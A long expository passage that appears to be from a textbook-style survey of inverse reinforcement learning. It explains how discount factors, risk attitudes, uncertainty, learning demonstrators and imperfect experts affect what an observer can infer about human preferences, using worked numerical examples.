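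The last two columns come from a different method, which finds a single set of weights for all the driver's goals. A similarity of 1 means the recovered weights are in the same proportions as the true ones. The return measures how well a car would do, by the driver's true standards, if it followed the recovered weights. The best possible trajectory scores 1, and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0. Both shorter horizons gave better results than 7 steps. The weights recovered from the 3-step driver were closer to the true ones than those from the 5-step driver, but the 5-step driver's produced the best return, so more accurate weights did not always lead to better driving.

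This part of the test used only one true weight on speed. Chan and colleagues also started the search at the true weights so that it wouldn't get stuck on a poor solution. The similarity scores therefore measure how far the driver's behaviour pulled the estimate away from the truth, and a learner that had to start from a guess could do worse.

The driving test also lacks a perfect planner. Chan and colleagues could not compute the best trajectory directly, so they treated the driver who planned 7 steps ahead as the rational one. A driver who looked much further ahead might behave differently. The result also has an obvious drawback, because the informative behaviour is leaving the road.

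Researchers have started to apply the general finding to language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites it as a reason to model the biases of the annotators who compare responses. This goes beyond the original evidence, because none of the simulated people in Chan and colleagues' tests compared two pieces of text.

### Comparing people who look different distances ahead

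An observer can also learn from comparing a short-sighted person with a far-sighted one. A single person's behaviour reflects both the reward for an action and the value of whatever comes next, and people with different discount factors weigh the two differently.

In the house-and-garden example, someone with γ = 0.5 behaves the same way under both reward functions. Someone with γ = 0.9 goes out and stays out only if they enjoy the garden, so watching that person as well would show which reward function is right.

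Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for people whose choices are noisy in roughly the Boltzmann way. If two such people share a reward function but have different discount factors, their policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant. The observer must know both discount factors and how noisy the choices are. The available actions must also have sufficiently different consequences. The house and garden meet this last condition.

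In practice, an observer rarely knows anyone's discount factor. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, show that more reward functions fit the same behaviour when the discount factors are unknown. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, there may be no reward function that fits, or exactly one, apart from an added constant, which may be wrong. A perfect fit to everyone's behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the observer has found the true preferences. Observing more people may help. In the paper's experiments with more than two demonstrators, only a narrow range of discount factors could explain all of their behaviour.

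### What a known bias can still hide

Even when the observer knows the bias exactly and has unlimited data, some important ambiguity can remain. The naïve gym member, who joins and then goes home, might have either of these reward functions:

| | Wants to be fit | Likes signing up |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | 0 |
| After-effects of exercise | 30 | −2 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

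Whether the person wants to be fit or just likes signing up, they prefer joining to going home by a margin of 1 at the start, and prefer going home to exercising by a margin of 1 after they have joined. Because the margins are the same in both cases, random errors in the person's choices would not help the observer tell which preference they have. But a helper who doesn't discount the future would encourage exercise if the person wants to be fit, and would let them join and go home if they just like signing up.

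Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment where the sequence of choices must end within a fixed number of steps. If the learner and the person it observes put different weights on a reward one step away, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the person but calls for different behaviour from the learner. This holds for any pattern of discounting, whether or not the person foresees their own changes of mind. A learner designed to correct for someone's short-sightedness faces this problem because it has to weigh the future differently from the person it is meant to help.

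Prior knowledge can again remove some of the ambiguity. The observer in the first gym example knew the exact cost of both joining and exercising, which rules out the explanation that the person likes signing up. All the learners in Chan and colleagues' simulations also started with information about which states, squares or driving goals could matter to the person, and in the tests that measured log loss, they chose from at most 64 possible reward functions.

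## The case that uncertainty and attitudes to risk reveal trade-offs

When people must act before they know how things will turn out, their choices can show how much they care about something, even if they make no mistakes. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor might treat someone who isn't having one, or fail to treat someone who is. Decisions about doubtful cases reveal how bad the doctor thinks one outcome is compared with the other. Researchers call the task of inferring this preference inverse decision theory.

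Suppose an unnecessary treatment costs c and a missed heart attack costs 1 − c. The two costs add up to 1 because only their ratio affects the decision. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the average loss from each choice is

treat: c × (1 − q)

don't treat: (1 − c) × q

Treating and not treating are equally good when q = c, so the doctor should treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is above c. A doctor with c = 0.1 thinks a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and treats anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of having a heart attack.

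If the doctor had a perfect test, every patient's probability would be 0 or 1, and doctors with c = 0.1 and c = 0.9 would treat exactly the same patients. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reliably estimate c from such clear cases, however many there are. Similarly, nearly everyone would convict a person who has confessed and whose guilt is beyond dispute, but a verdict based on circumstantial evidence shows how a juror weighs convicting the innocent against freeing the guilty.

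A doctor who made Boltzmann-rational slips would reveal c even in clear cases. With β = 10 and c = 0.2, the doctor would fail to treat 0.03 per cent of patients who were certainly having a heart attack and would treat 12 per cent of those who certainly were not. The log odds of a correct decision would be 8 and 2, and their ratio gives c. But Laidlaw and Russell doubt that doctors fail at random to treat obvious heart attacks. In their account, the information comes from the doctor's situation, and the doctor need not make any errors.

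### How many decisions it takes

To find c, the observer looks for the probability at which the doctor switches from not treating to treating. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate will be within ε of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions is at least

ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

Here p_c measures how common borderline cases are. It equals 1 if every probability between 0 and 1 is equally common. For an error of at most 0.05 and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the formula gives ln(40)/0.05, so 74 decisions are enough.

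If the observer sees the doctor treat a patient whose probability is at most 5 percentage points above c, and not treat one whose probability is at most 5 points below c, any estimate that fits both decisions must be within 0.05 of c. The chance that all 74 patients fall outside a given one of these ranges is 0.95⁷⁴, or about 2.2 per cent, so the chance that either range contains no patients is below 5 per cent.

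If borderline cases are a tenth as common, the observer needs 738 decisions instead of about 74. Halving the permitted error only doubles the original number, to 148. When an observer estimates values from random errors, halving the error takes about four times as many choices. The doctor's threshold is easier to locate because the doctor applies it without random errors. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

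An observer can also use thresholds to check whether a doctor treats different groups by the same standard. Comparing treatment rates can be misleading, because a doctor might treat a larger share of insured patients than uninsured ones only because a larger share of them are at high risk. But if the doctor's c differs between groups, the doctor is weighing the same mistakes differently.

All of this assumes that the observer knows each patient's probability of a heart attack and that the doctor judges it correctly. A doctor with c = 0.2 who overestimates every probability by half would start treating patients at a true probability of about 13 per cent. The observer would conclude that c is 0.13, mistaking the doctor's overestimates for a stronger fear of missing heart attacks.

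### A doctor who ignores some of the evidence

Laidlaw and Russell also allow for one kind of systematic error, in which the doctor considers only some of the possible decision rules and picks the best of those. For example, a busy doctor might look at blood pressure and heart rate but ignore the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

In a hypothetical group of patients with the same blood pressure and heart rate, half have an abnormal ECG and a 60 per cent chance of a heart attack, and half have a normal ECG and a 10 per cent chance. A doctor who ignores the ECGs estimates a 35 per cent chance for every patient and treats them all because that is above c = 0.3. An observer who thinks the doctor read the ECGs will believe the doctor knowingly treated patients with a 10 per cent chance, and will wrongly conclude that c is at most 0.1, while an observer who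 knows the doctor ignored them will correctly conclude that c is at most 0.35.

If the observer knows which evidence the doctor uses, the formula for the number of decisions stays the same, except that p_c now describes the probabilities based on that evidence. The proof requires that raising c can only change decisions to treat into decisions not to treat, which is true of a doctor who makes the best use of limited evidence.

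This result implies that ignoring evidence can make the doctor's preference easier to infer. If the ECG were a perfect test, a doctor who used it would face only clear cases and reveal nothing about c. A doctor who ignored it would have to rely on blood pressure and heart rate, which leave the diagnosis uncertain. That doctor's choices would reveal c, but the patients would get worse treatment.

Often, the observer doesn't know what the doctor is ignoring. The number of decisions needed then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions. Laidlaw and Russell show that some cases require this many. The number also grows with the variety of rules the doctor might be using. If the doctor relies on a few of many available pieces of evidence, the number of decisions grows in proportion to the number of pieces used,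 but only with the logarithm of the number available.

Even unlimited data may not be enough to infer c. In another example, each patient has two test scores, which are always both positive or both negative. One doctor looks only at the first score and has c = 0.4, while another looks only at the second and has c = 0.6. Given how the scores relate to heart attacks, the best rule for each doctor is to treat patients with positive scores, so they always make the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell rule out such coincidences with a smoothness condition. Under this condition, two ways of using the evidence that produce identical decisions at one value of c must also do so at others. The example violates the condition because doctors with a slightly different c would use a cutoff other than zero, and those using the first score would then treat different patients from those using the second.

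To learn c, an observer has to know what kind of mistakes the doctor makes, not just that the doctor does nearly as well as possible. Suppose every probability of a heart attack is equally common and the doctor treats patients whose probability is above 45 per cent. This rule is perfect if c is 0.45. If c is 0.55, the doctor's average loss is 0.129, when the lowest possible is 0.124. An observer who knows only that the doctor is within 5 per cent of the best possible result can't tell which value is right, and more data wouldn't help. This is because the treatment of borderline patients reveals c, but mistakes about those patients add little to the average loss.

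### What a cautious person reveals

The doctor in these examples is risk-neutral, which means judging gambles only by their average loss. A risk-averse person will accept a higher average loss to avoid the worst outcomes, and these choices can reveal preferences that a risk-neutral person's choices do not.

Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an employee has to attend a company boat trip or a company karaoke evening. An observer knows that the boat trip is worth 10 to the employee, but not whether karaoke is worth 6 or −6. The employee can choose between two versions of the coin toss.

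| | If the employee likes karaoke | If the employee dislikes karaoke |
|---|---|---|
| One event or the other | 10 or 6 (average 8) | 10 or −6 (average 2) |
| Both events or neither | 16 or 0 (average 8) | 4 or 0 (average 2) |

The two versions have the same average whether or not the employee likes karaoke, so a risk-neutral employee has no reason to prefer one, and an observer learns nothing about karaoke from the choice. A risk-averse employee prefers the version with less spread. If they like karaoke, that is the version with one event or the other, and if they dislike it, the version with both or neither. An observer who knows that the employee is risk-averse therefore gains a full bit of information from a single choice, which is whether the employee likes karaoke.

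### Ways to model attitudes to risk

To use such choices, a learner needs a model of how people judge gambles. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extend earlier work led by Anirudha Majumdar that represents caution as doubt about probabilities. The person considers a set of possible probabilities, which the paper calls the risk envelope, and judges each gamble by the least favourable of them:

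value of a gamble = lowest average reward over all the probabilities in the envelope

If the envelope contains only the true probabilities, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every possibility, they judge each gamble by its worst outcome. For example, an employee might allow for up to a 75 per cent chance of losing any coin toss. If they like karaoke, they value "one or the other" at 7 and "both or neither" at 4. If they dislike it, the values are −2 and 1.

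Mathematicians call such risk measures coherent and define them by four conditions. A gamble that never costs more than another is no riskier. Adding a guaranteed cost raises the risk by exactly that cost. Doubling every cost doubles the risk. Finally, the risk of two gambles together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks, so combining them never adds risk.

This approach can explain the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins 10 dollars. No single belief about the second urn can justify both preferences. But under this approach, someone who thinks the second urn's share of red balls could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent values a draw from it at 4 dollars whichever colour wins, and a draw from the first urn at 5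 dollars.

When the learner already knows the person's cost function (how bad each outcome is for them), every observed action rules out some possible envelopes. Singh and colleagues prove that, with enough varied observations, the learner will predict the person's actions perfectly. The proof covers single decisions and requires the cost function to be convex. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, the estimated envelope was close to the true one after about 20 observations.

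They also tested a version for sequences of decisions on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. After training on a minute of data from each driver, the risk-sensitive model predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral one, especially when a crash was possible. This is evidence that attitudes to risk affect how people drive, but it doesn't show that the model recovered the drivers' preferences, because nobody had an independent measure of them.

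Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the value function from prospect theory, which treats gains and losses differently:

value of a gain of y = k₊ × y^ζ₊

value of a loss of y = −k₋ × y^ζ₋

The person is loss-averse if k₋ is larger than k₊. If both exponents are below 1, as experiments suggest they usually are, the person avoids risk when choosing between possible gains and seeks it when choosing between possible losses.

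Chan and colleagues applied loss aversion directly to rewards, and it didn't help their learner. Ratliff and Mazumdar instead apply the value function to surprises, the differences between how a step turns out and what the person expected. An action's value is the expectation at which pleasant surprises and disappointments balance. For example, if disappointments count three times as much as equal pleasant surprises, a coin toss between 100 and nothing is worth 25. Winning is a pleasant surprise of 75, and losing is a disappointment of 25, which counts as 75.

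This person assigns every fair coin toss, including those in the karaoke example, the same value as the person who allows for a 75 per cent chance of losing does. An observer who saw only choices between fair coin tosses could therefore never tell which model was right.

Ratliff and Mazumdar estimate the parameters of the value function from behaviour, taking the rewards as given. In one test on a simulated person in a grid, they compared the correct type of value function with a simpler one that can't treat gains and losses in opposite ways. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points with the correct type and 5.4 with the simpler one, but both predicted the person's most likely path correctly. A learner can therefore predict someone's usual behaviour and still infer the wrong attitude to risk.

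A third approach uses a utility function, which describes how much a total reward is worth to the person. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the person maximises the expected utility of their total reward. Someone whose utility rises more slowly as the total grows is risk-averse. When outcomes are certain, the shape of the function doesn't affect choices, because every increasing utility function favours the largest total. So only choices under uncertainty can reveal that shape.

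In this model, people's choices can depend on what they have already earned. Someone might take a safe 50 euros over a chance at 150 when they have nothing, but take the chance once they have 1,000 euros. A learner that looks only at the current options would treat these choices as inconsistent. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point in a five-step game, and 10 gave answers that depended on their winnings so far. The sample is small and the choices were hypothetical, but most existing models can't represent this behaviour.

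### Why one environment is not enough

Suppose someone prefers 50 euros for certain to a coin toss between 100 euros and nothing. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of 100 euros at 100, the utility of 50 euros must be at least 50. It could be 60 or 90. If the chance of winning rose to 75 per cent, the person would gamble with a utility of 60 but still take the 50 euros with a utility of 90.

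An observer who can vary the odds can find the point at which the person starts to gamble. If that point is an 80 per cent chance of winning, the utility of 50 euros is 80. The observer can repeat this for other sums. The same reasoning reveals the doctor's threshold, but there the observer doesn't need to vary the odds, because patients arrive with many different probabilities.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that behaviour in a single environment can fit two utility functions that share no optimal policy once the odds or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is nearly optimal under one fitting function can be much worse under another. If the observer knew every optimal policy in every possible environment, only one utility function would fit. No real observer could collect that much data, but the result shows that more varied observations can keep reducing the ambiguity.

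For some purposes, the learner doesn't need to determine the reward function completely. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof about ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, without attitudes to risk. It shows that if actions lead to new states in sufficiently different ways across the observed environments, what the learner infers will carry over to new environments, even if some ambiguity about the reward function remains.

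### When the attitude to risk is also unknown

The observer in the karaoke example knew that the employee was risk-averse. A risk-seeking employee would make the opposite choices, so "both or neither" could come from a risk-averse person who dislikes karaoke or a risk-seeking person who likes it. If the observer thinks the two attitudes to risk are equally likely, the choice reveals nothing about whether the employee likes karaoke. If the observer is 90 per cent sure that the employee is risk-averse, the choice provides 0.53 bits of information instead of 1.

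The doctor's threshold has the same problem. Imagine a doctor who thinks any estimated probability could be wrong by up to w in either direction, and who judges each choice by the worst case. This doctor starts treating patients when the estimated probability reaches

c + 2cw − w

With c = 0.2 and w = 0.1, the threshold is 0.14, the same as for a risk-neutral doctor with c = 0.14. The observer therefore can't infer both c and w from the threshold alone. To separate them, the observer could compare these decisions with others in which the doctor has no doubt about the probabilities.

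Singh and colleagues try to infer a person's costs and attitude to risk together. They assume that the person's total cost is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance, with unknown weights. The person's behaviour then depends on a table in which each entry is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the weight on a feature. Because the probabilities and the weights each add up to 1, the learner can recover both by adding up the rows and columns. But to keep the calculation manageable, the method doesn't require the entries to be products of this kind, so it generally separates the probabilities from the weights only approximately. In a simulation with 200 observations and three features, the estimated weights were close to the true ones.

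Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, let the learner design the environments. The learner starts with a finite list of possible combinations of costs, attitude to risk and, for long-term decisions, discount factor. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, any two combinations lead to different choices in at least one environment. The learner will therefore eventually identify the right combination even with randomly designed environments, and in simulations it did so much faster with carefully designed ones. The proof assumes that the list includes the right combination and that the person always chooses optimally.

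In the karaoke example, the observer could first ask the employee to choose between a guaranteed 8 euros and a coin toss between 16 euros and nothing. This would show whether the employee is cautious about money. If they are equally cautious about social events, their choice between the two versions of the coin toss reveals what they think of karaoke.

### Whether risk aversion is a mistake

Researchers disagree about whether risk aversion is an error. Ratliff and Mazumdar introduce their model by noting that people behave "in ways that are not completely rational". Cheng and colleagues argue that a full account of human values should include attitudes to risk. An observer can infer the same things from a cautious person's choices on either view, but how to help that person depends on which view is correct. Suppose an investor prefers a certain return of 3 per cent to an even chance of gaining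 10 per cent or losing 2, which averages 4 per cent. A financial adviser who thinks this is a mistake would choose the riskier investment for the investor, while one who thinks it is a preference would choose the certain return.

One argument for calling risk aversion a preference is that money becomes less useful as people get more of it. If the first 50 euros pay for food and the next 50 for a treat, it makes sense to take a certain 50 over a coin toss for 100. Someone who makes that choice would then be risk-neutral under a reward function that measured benefit to them rather than euros.

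This can't be the whole explanation, because people are also cautious about modest sums. Singh and colleagues cite the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem that a utility function curved enough to explain this caution implies absurd caution about large sums. With an exponential utility function, for example, anyone who refuses a coin toss to lose 100 euros or win 110 must also refuse a toss to lose 1,000 euros or win any amount, however large.

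The case for calling caution an error is strongest when the caution depends on how the choice is described. In its usual form, prospect theory measures gains and losses from what the person already has. With the numbers that Ratliff and Mazumdar used for one of their simulated people (k₊ = 1, k₋ = 2, ζ₊ = 0.7 and ζ₋ = 0.9), a certain gain of 50 euros has a value of 15.5, and a coin toss to gain 100 or nothing has a value of 12.6, so the person takes the 50 euros. If we first give the person 100 euros and then offer a choice between losing 50 for certain and a coin toss to lose 100 or nothing, the values are −67.6 and −63.1, so the person gambles. In both cases, the options are to end up with 50 euros for certain or to have an even chance of 100 or nothing, so at least one of the choices fails to reflect what the person wants.

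The Ellsberg paradox is harder to classify as a bias or a preference. Preferring the urn with known proportions conflicts with any single belief about the other urn, but a person could understand this and still prefer to know the odds. A helper could describe the same gamble in several ways and see how much of the person's caution remains. If the caution changes with the wording, it is probably a bias. It is more likely to be a preference if the person maintains it after seeing all the descriptions.

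## What learners and groups of imperfect people reveal

The doctor, the employee and the investor had settled habits, but someone new to a task changes what they do as they learn. A new customer at the café might order C twice and B six times before settling on A. Their later orders show only that A is their favourite, but the earlier ones suggest that the customer also prefers B to C, because they gave up on C sooner.

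Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that when Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers in a 1998 paper, he raised the possibility of inferring preferences from a demonstrator who is still learning. Most later work has assumed that the demonstrator has finished learning.

### What a beginner's reactions reveal

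*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example in which a beginner reveals a preference that an expert can't. In a version with a vending machine, one button usually delivers an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the machine swaps them. If ε is 0.5, the buttons make no difference. An expert knows this and presses at random, so an observer never finds out which fruit the expert prefers. A beginner thinks the button they pressed determined the fruit they got. If they get an apple and press the same button again, they probably prefer apples, and if they switch, they probably prefer bananas.

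The beginner's second press reveals the same amount whatever ε is. The expert reveals more than the beginner when the buttons are reliable and less when they are not.

Learners can also help an observer distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. Giles and Chan shaped one reward function in three ways, so that a Boltzmann-rational expert would behave identically under the original and all three variants. The observer learned nothing about which was right from watching the expert, but was almost certain after watching a learner with β = 5 make 500 attempts.

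The house and garden example shows why this works. Stepping outside gives an immediate reward of 0 under the first version of the person's preferences and 3 under the second. Someone who initially expects every action to be worth 0 will become keener to go out again only if they have the second version. But the observer has to know what the person expected at the start. Someone with the first version who initially expects every action in the garden to be worth 6 will learn in the same way as someone with the second version who initially expects every action to be worth 0.

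Giles and Chan also simulated learners on a grid of 25 squares with two rewards and a hole. The learner revealed more than the expert when both made many random errors (β = 2), but less when both made few (β = 10). In small random environments, each attempt by the learner revealed less than one by the expert, but 200 attempts together revealed more. The expert kept demonstrating roughly the same good plan, while the learner reacted to many different experiences.

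After 181 attempts, an observer that mistook the learner on the grid for an expert gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4 per cent it had started with. An observer that knew the learner was still learning, but had the details wrong, did better. The learning rule has a setting between 0 and 1 for how far the learner looks ahead when judging an experience. When the true setting was 0.5, an observer that assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 per cent. All of these learners were simulated, and Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn in this way.

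### When someone gives up on an option

Guo and colleagues study a simpler problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. The observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. One common strategy is to try every option in turn and drop an option once its average payoff is clearly below the best. Small differences take longer to detect, so the time at which the person drops an option shows how much worse it is:

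gap between the option and the best ≈ 2 × √( 2 ln T / n )

Here T is the total number of choices the person plans to make, and n is the number of times they tried the option before dropping it. Suppose a laboratory plans 20,000 tests of ways to charge a battery and scores each result between 0 and 1. A method it drops after 300 tests is about 0.51 worse than the best method, and one it drops after 1,000 tests is about 0.28 worse.

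The formula depends on how cautious the person is about dropping options. An observer who knows the strategy but not the level of caution can still infer the relative sizes of the gaps, for example that one option is twice as far below the best as another.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any strategy. If someone tries an option n times, the observer's error in estimating its value can't in general shrink faster than 1/√n. The person therefore has to try poor options more often for the observer to learn their values precisely.

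When a person tries poor options, an observer can learn how much worse those options are only if the person's exploration depends on the payoffs. Someone who tried options at random for a fixed period and then committed to the one with the best average would make the same choices whether the rejected options were slightly worse or terrible.

### Learning by small adjustments

Another approach assumes that people gradually shift towards whatever works better than average. Suppose the café's dishes A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, and a new customer starts by ordering each equally often. Policy gradient, a common learning rule, adjusts the customer's choice probabilities in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. After one adjustment of a certain size, the customer orders A 48.0 per cent of the time, B 34.4 per cent and C 17.6 per cent.

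The log odds of A over B have risen from 0 to 0.33, and those of B over C from 0 to 0.67. An observer who knows the rule can infer that the gap in value between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, even without knowing the size of the adjustment. The customer may eventually order only A, but the observer can already infer the relative values of all three dishes from this first change.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, apply this idea to sequences of actions. In their example, a driver learning a new circuit gets into dangerous situations that an expert would avoid, and so shows an observer which situations are bad. Their method treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features and finds the weights that best explain each change in the driver's policy. It estimates the policies and the sizes of the changes from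 behaviour.

*Learning from a Learner* (2019), an earlier method by Jacq and colleagues, assumes that each policy is better than the last. Ramponi and colleagues object that people can get temporarily worse when they make mistakes. They tested both methods on four kinds of simulated learner in a grid. Their own method recovered the weights for all four, although only one learner explicitly followed the gradient. The earlier method failed on that learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also uses only states and actions, but assumes that the adjustments are small and that the observer knows their size.

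### What an observer can infer without knowing the learning rule

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how much an observer can infer from more general assumptions about the learner. The first assumption is that the learner's regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time, grows more slowly than the number of choices. If regret after T choices is √T, for example, the average loss per choice is 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000.

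An observer can learn to act well from such a person by copying them. It gives a value of 1 to the person's last action and 0 to everything else, so it makes the same choices as the person, one step later. If rewards are between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most 1 more than the person's, because it has to guess only once. With several states, it copies the person's last action in each state, and the extra loss is at most 1 per state.

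However, the observer may learn nothing else. Suppose the customer orders A on every visit. The three dishes might all be worth 1/3, or A might be worth 1 and the others nothing. The customer has no regret in either case, so both fit the assumption. Any estimate of A's value must be wrong by at least 1/3 in one of the two cases, however long the observer watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that low regret alone doesn't guarantee that an observer will learn anything beyond the best action.

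The customer in this example never tries B or C. Guo and colleagues get a better result because their learner has to try every option and the observer knows the rule for dropping one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second assumption is that the person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current estimates of the values, with a constant β that the observer knows. These estimates must approach the true values quickly enough that their total error also grows more slowly than the number of choices. The observer can then invert the choice shares, as it would for someone who had finished learning:

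value of a = [ ln(share of a) − average of ln(share) over all options ] / β

Subtracting the average makes the values add up to zero, because choices can't reveal a constant added to all of them.

Suppose the dishes are worth 3, 2 and 0 and β is 1. The customer orders each dish equally often for the first 100 visits and then learns the true values all at once. If their orders match the expected shares, the observer's estimates are as follows.

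| | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 visits | 0 | 0 |
| After 1,000 visits | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| After 10,000 visits | 0.99 | 1.92 |
| True gap | 1 | 2 |

With this method, the early mistakes only hinder the observer, because they make the dishes look more alike than they are until later orders outweigh them. The information comes from the random errors the customer keeps making after learning, not from the learning itself.

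The proven limit on the observer's error has two parts, one from estimating the shares from a limited number of choices and the other from the learner's own errors about the values. If the learner's total error grows in proportion to √T, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

Both parts are larger when the person rarely chooses one of the options, so the guarantee is weak if one option is much worse than the rest. It also doesn't apply until the person has tried every option at least once.

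Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can predict a Boltzmann-rational learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error that grows only in proportion to √T. They show that this would also limit the loss from acting on the inferred values. The existing proof already limits this loss, because if every estimated value is within 0.1 of the truth, the option that looks best can't be more than 0.2 worse than the true best. Unlike that limit, the conjectured one wouldn't depend on how rarely the person chooses the worst option.

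With several states, the averaging method recovers each action's long-run value up to a separate constant for each state. This is enough to compare actions within a state, but not to tell which of the two versions of the house-and-garden preferences is right.

### Two people with different discount factors

Cao and colleagues describe exactly which reward functions fit one person's noisy policy. For any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one reward function fits. With 10 states and 5 actions, for example, there are 50 unknown rewards. The policy provides 4 independent numbers for each state, because the five probabilities must add up to 1. Those 40 numbers leave 10 degrees of freedom, one for each state.

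This is why it helps to watch a second person with a different discount factor. Suppose two people share the first version of the house-and-garden preferences and are both Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| In the house, goes out | 73.1% (log odds 1.0) | 85.8% (log odds 1.8) |
| In the garden, stays | 95.3% (log odds 3.0) | 97.8% (log odds 3.8) |

Both people usually go out and stay out. For anyone with this pattern, the log odds of going out are

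x + γw

where x is the immediate reward for going out minus the reward for staying in the house, and w is the reward for staying in the garden minus the reward for going out. The observer therefore has two equations:

x + 0.5w = 1.0

x + 0.9w = 1.8

The only solution is w = 2 and x = 0, so going out is worth the same as staying in the house, and staying in the garden is worth 2 more. The log odds of staying in the garden show that going back in is also worth 2 less than staying there. These are the rewards in the first version, up to an added constant.

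The two discount factors need to be far enough apart. In this example, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the log odds would change w by 0.25. If the discount factors were 0.5 and 0.55, the same error would change w by 2. Cao and colleagues give a similar warning for the general case, because an observer always has to estimate policies from limited data.

Cao and colleagues also tested the result in a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. Using only the policy for γ = 0.95, a computer search found incorrect reward functions that reproduced the policy almost perfectly. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the search recovered the true reward function up to a constant, with small numerical errors. The search used the exact policies, so the test did not address the problem of limited data.

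Two people rarely have exactly the same preferences. Cao and colleagues' proof also applies when the observer watches one person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. This avoids the problem if the person's preferences stay the same.

### Imperfect experts of known quality

An observer can also combine evidence from people who differ in skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers an observer who watches one perfect expert and several less skilled people with the same goal, such as professional and amateur racing drivers. The observer doesn't know why the others make mistakes but does know a limit on how much each person's mistakes could worsen their results.

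Suppose one customer at the café chooses perfectly and always orders A. A second customer has the same tastes but always orders B, and the observer knows that they lose at most 1 in value per visit by doing so. B must therefore be worth at most 1 less than A. If the observer knew that A was worth 10, but not whether B was worth 9 and the third dish 0 or the other way around, the second customer's orders show that B is worth 9, because they would lose 10 per visit if it were worth 0.

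With less prior knowledge, the second customer's behaviour only narrows the possibilities. If each dish could be worth anything from 0 to 10, knowing that A is at least as good as B rules out half of the possible pairs of values, and knowing that the gap is at most 1 rules out 81 per cent of the rest. But C could still be better or worse than B.

The second customer is useful only because they choose differently from the first and lose little by doing so. If they also ordered A, their orders would tell the observer nothing new, and if their mistakes might leave them as much as 10 worse off, the observer would learn nothing from their orders of B.

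How much a limit on someone's losses reveals about their preferences also depends on how often they make the mistake. If the second customer ordered B only a tenth of the time, an average loss of at most 1 per visit would mean that B could be worth as much as 10 less than A. In a long sequence of decisions, someone with γ = 0.9 who makes the same mistake at every step has a total loss ten times the loss from one mistake. If the observer knows that this total is at most 1, the loss from each mistake can be at most 0.1.

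This approach needs more data, because the observer has to estimate each person's policy as well as the expert's. Poiani and colleagues prove that the observer can need many more observations when the less skilled people choose more randomly.

Measuring how much reward someone loses through mistakes can also be hard if the observer doesn't already know what that person wants. Lap times show how far an amateur driver is behind a professional, but they measure the full loss only if both drivers care only about speed. Other methods estimate each person's skill from their behaviour. If the observer has to guess the maximum loss, guessing too high is safer because it only leaves more reward functions possible, while guessing too low can rule out the true one.

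## The case against treating a biased person as merely error-prone

A bias helps an observer infer a person's preferences only if the observer knows about the bias. Most learners assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose options they value more with higher probability and make errors at random. If a person's errors follow a pattern instead, such a learner can treat these errors as evidence of what the person wants, and become more confident in the wrong answer each time they recur.

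### How false certainty builds up

Every afternoon, an office worker either buys a bun from a machine beside their desk or walks to the canteen for soup, which takes one step longer. The bun is worth 2 to them and the soup 3. But they are short-sighted, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, so the soup seems worth only 1.5 and they buy the bun.

A learner knows that the bun is worth 2, and thinks the soup is equally likely to be worth 3 or 1. It assumes that the worker doesn't discount the future and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. It expects the worker to buy the bun 27 per cent of the time if the soup is worth 3, and 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1. Each time the worker buys the bun, the learner multiplies its odds that the soup is worth 1 by 2.72.

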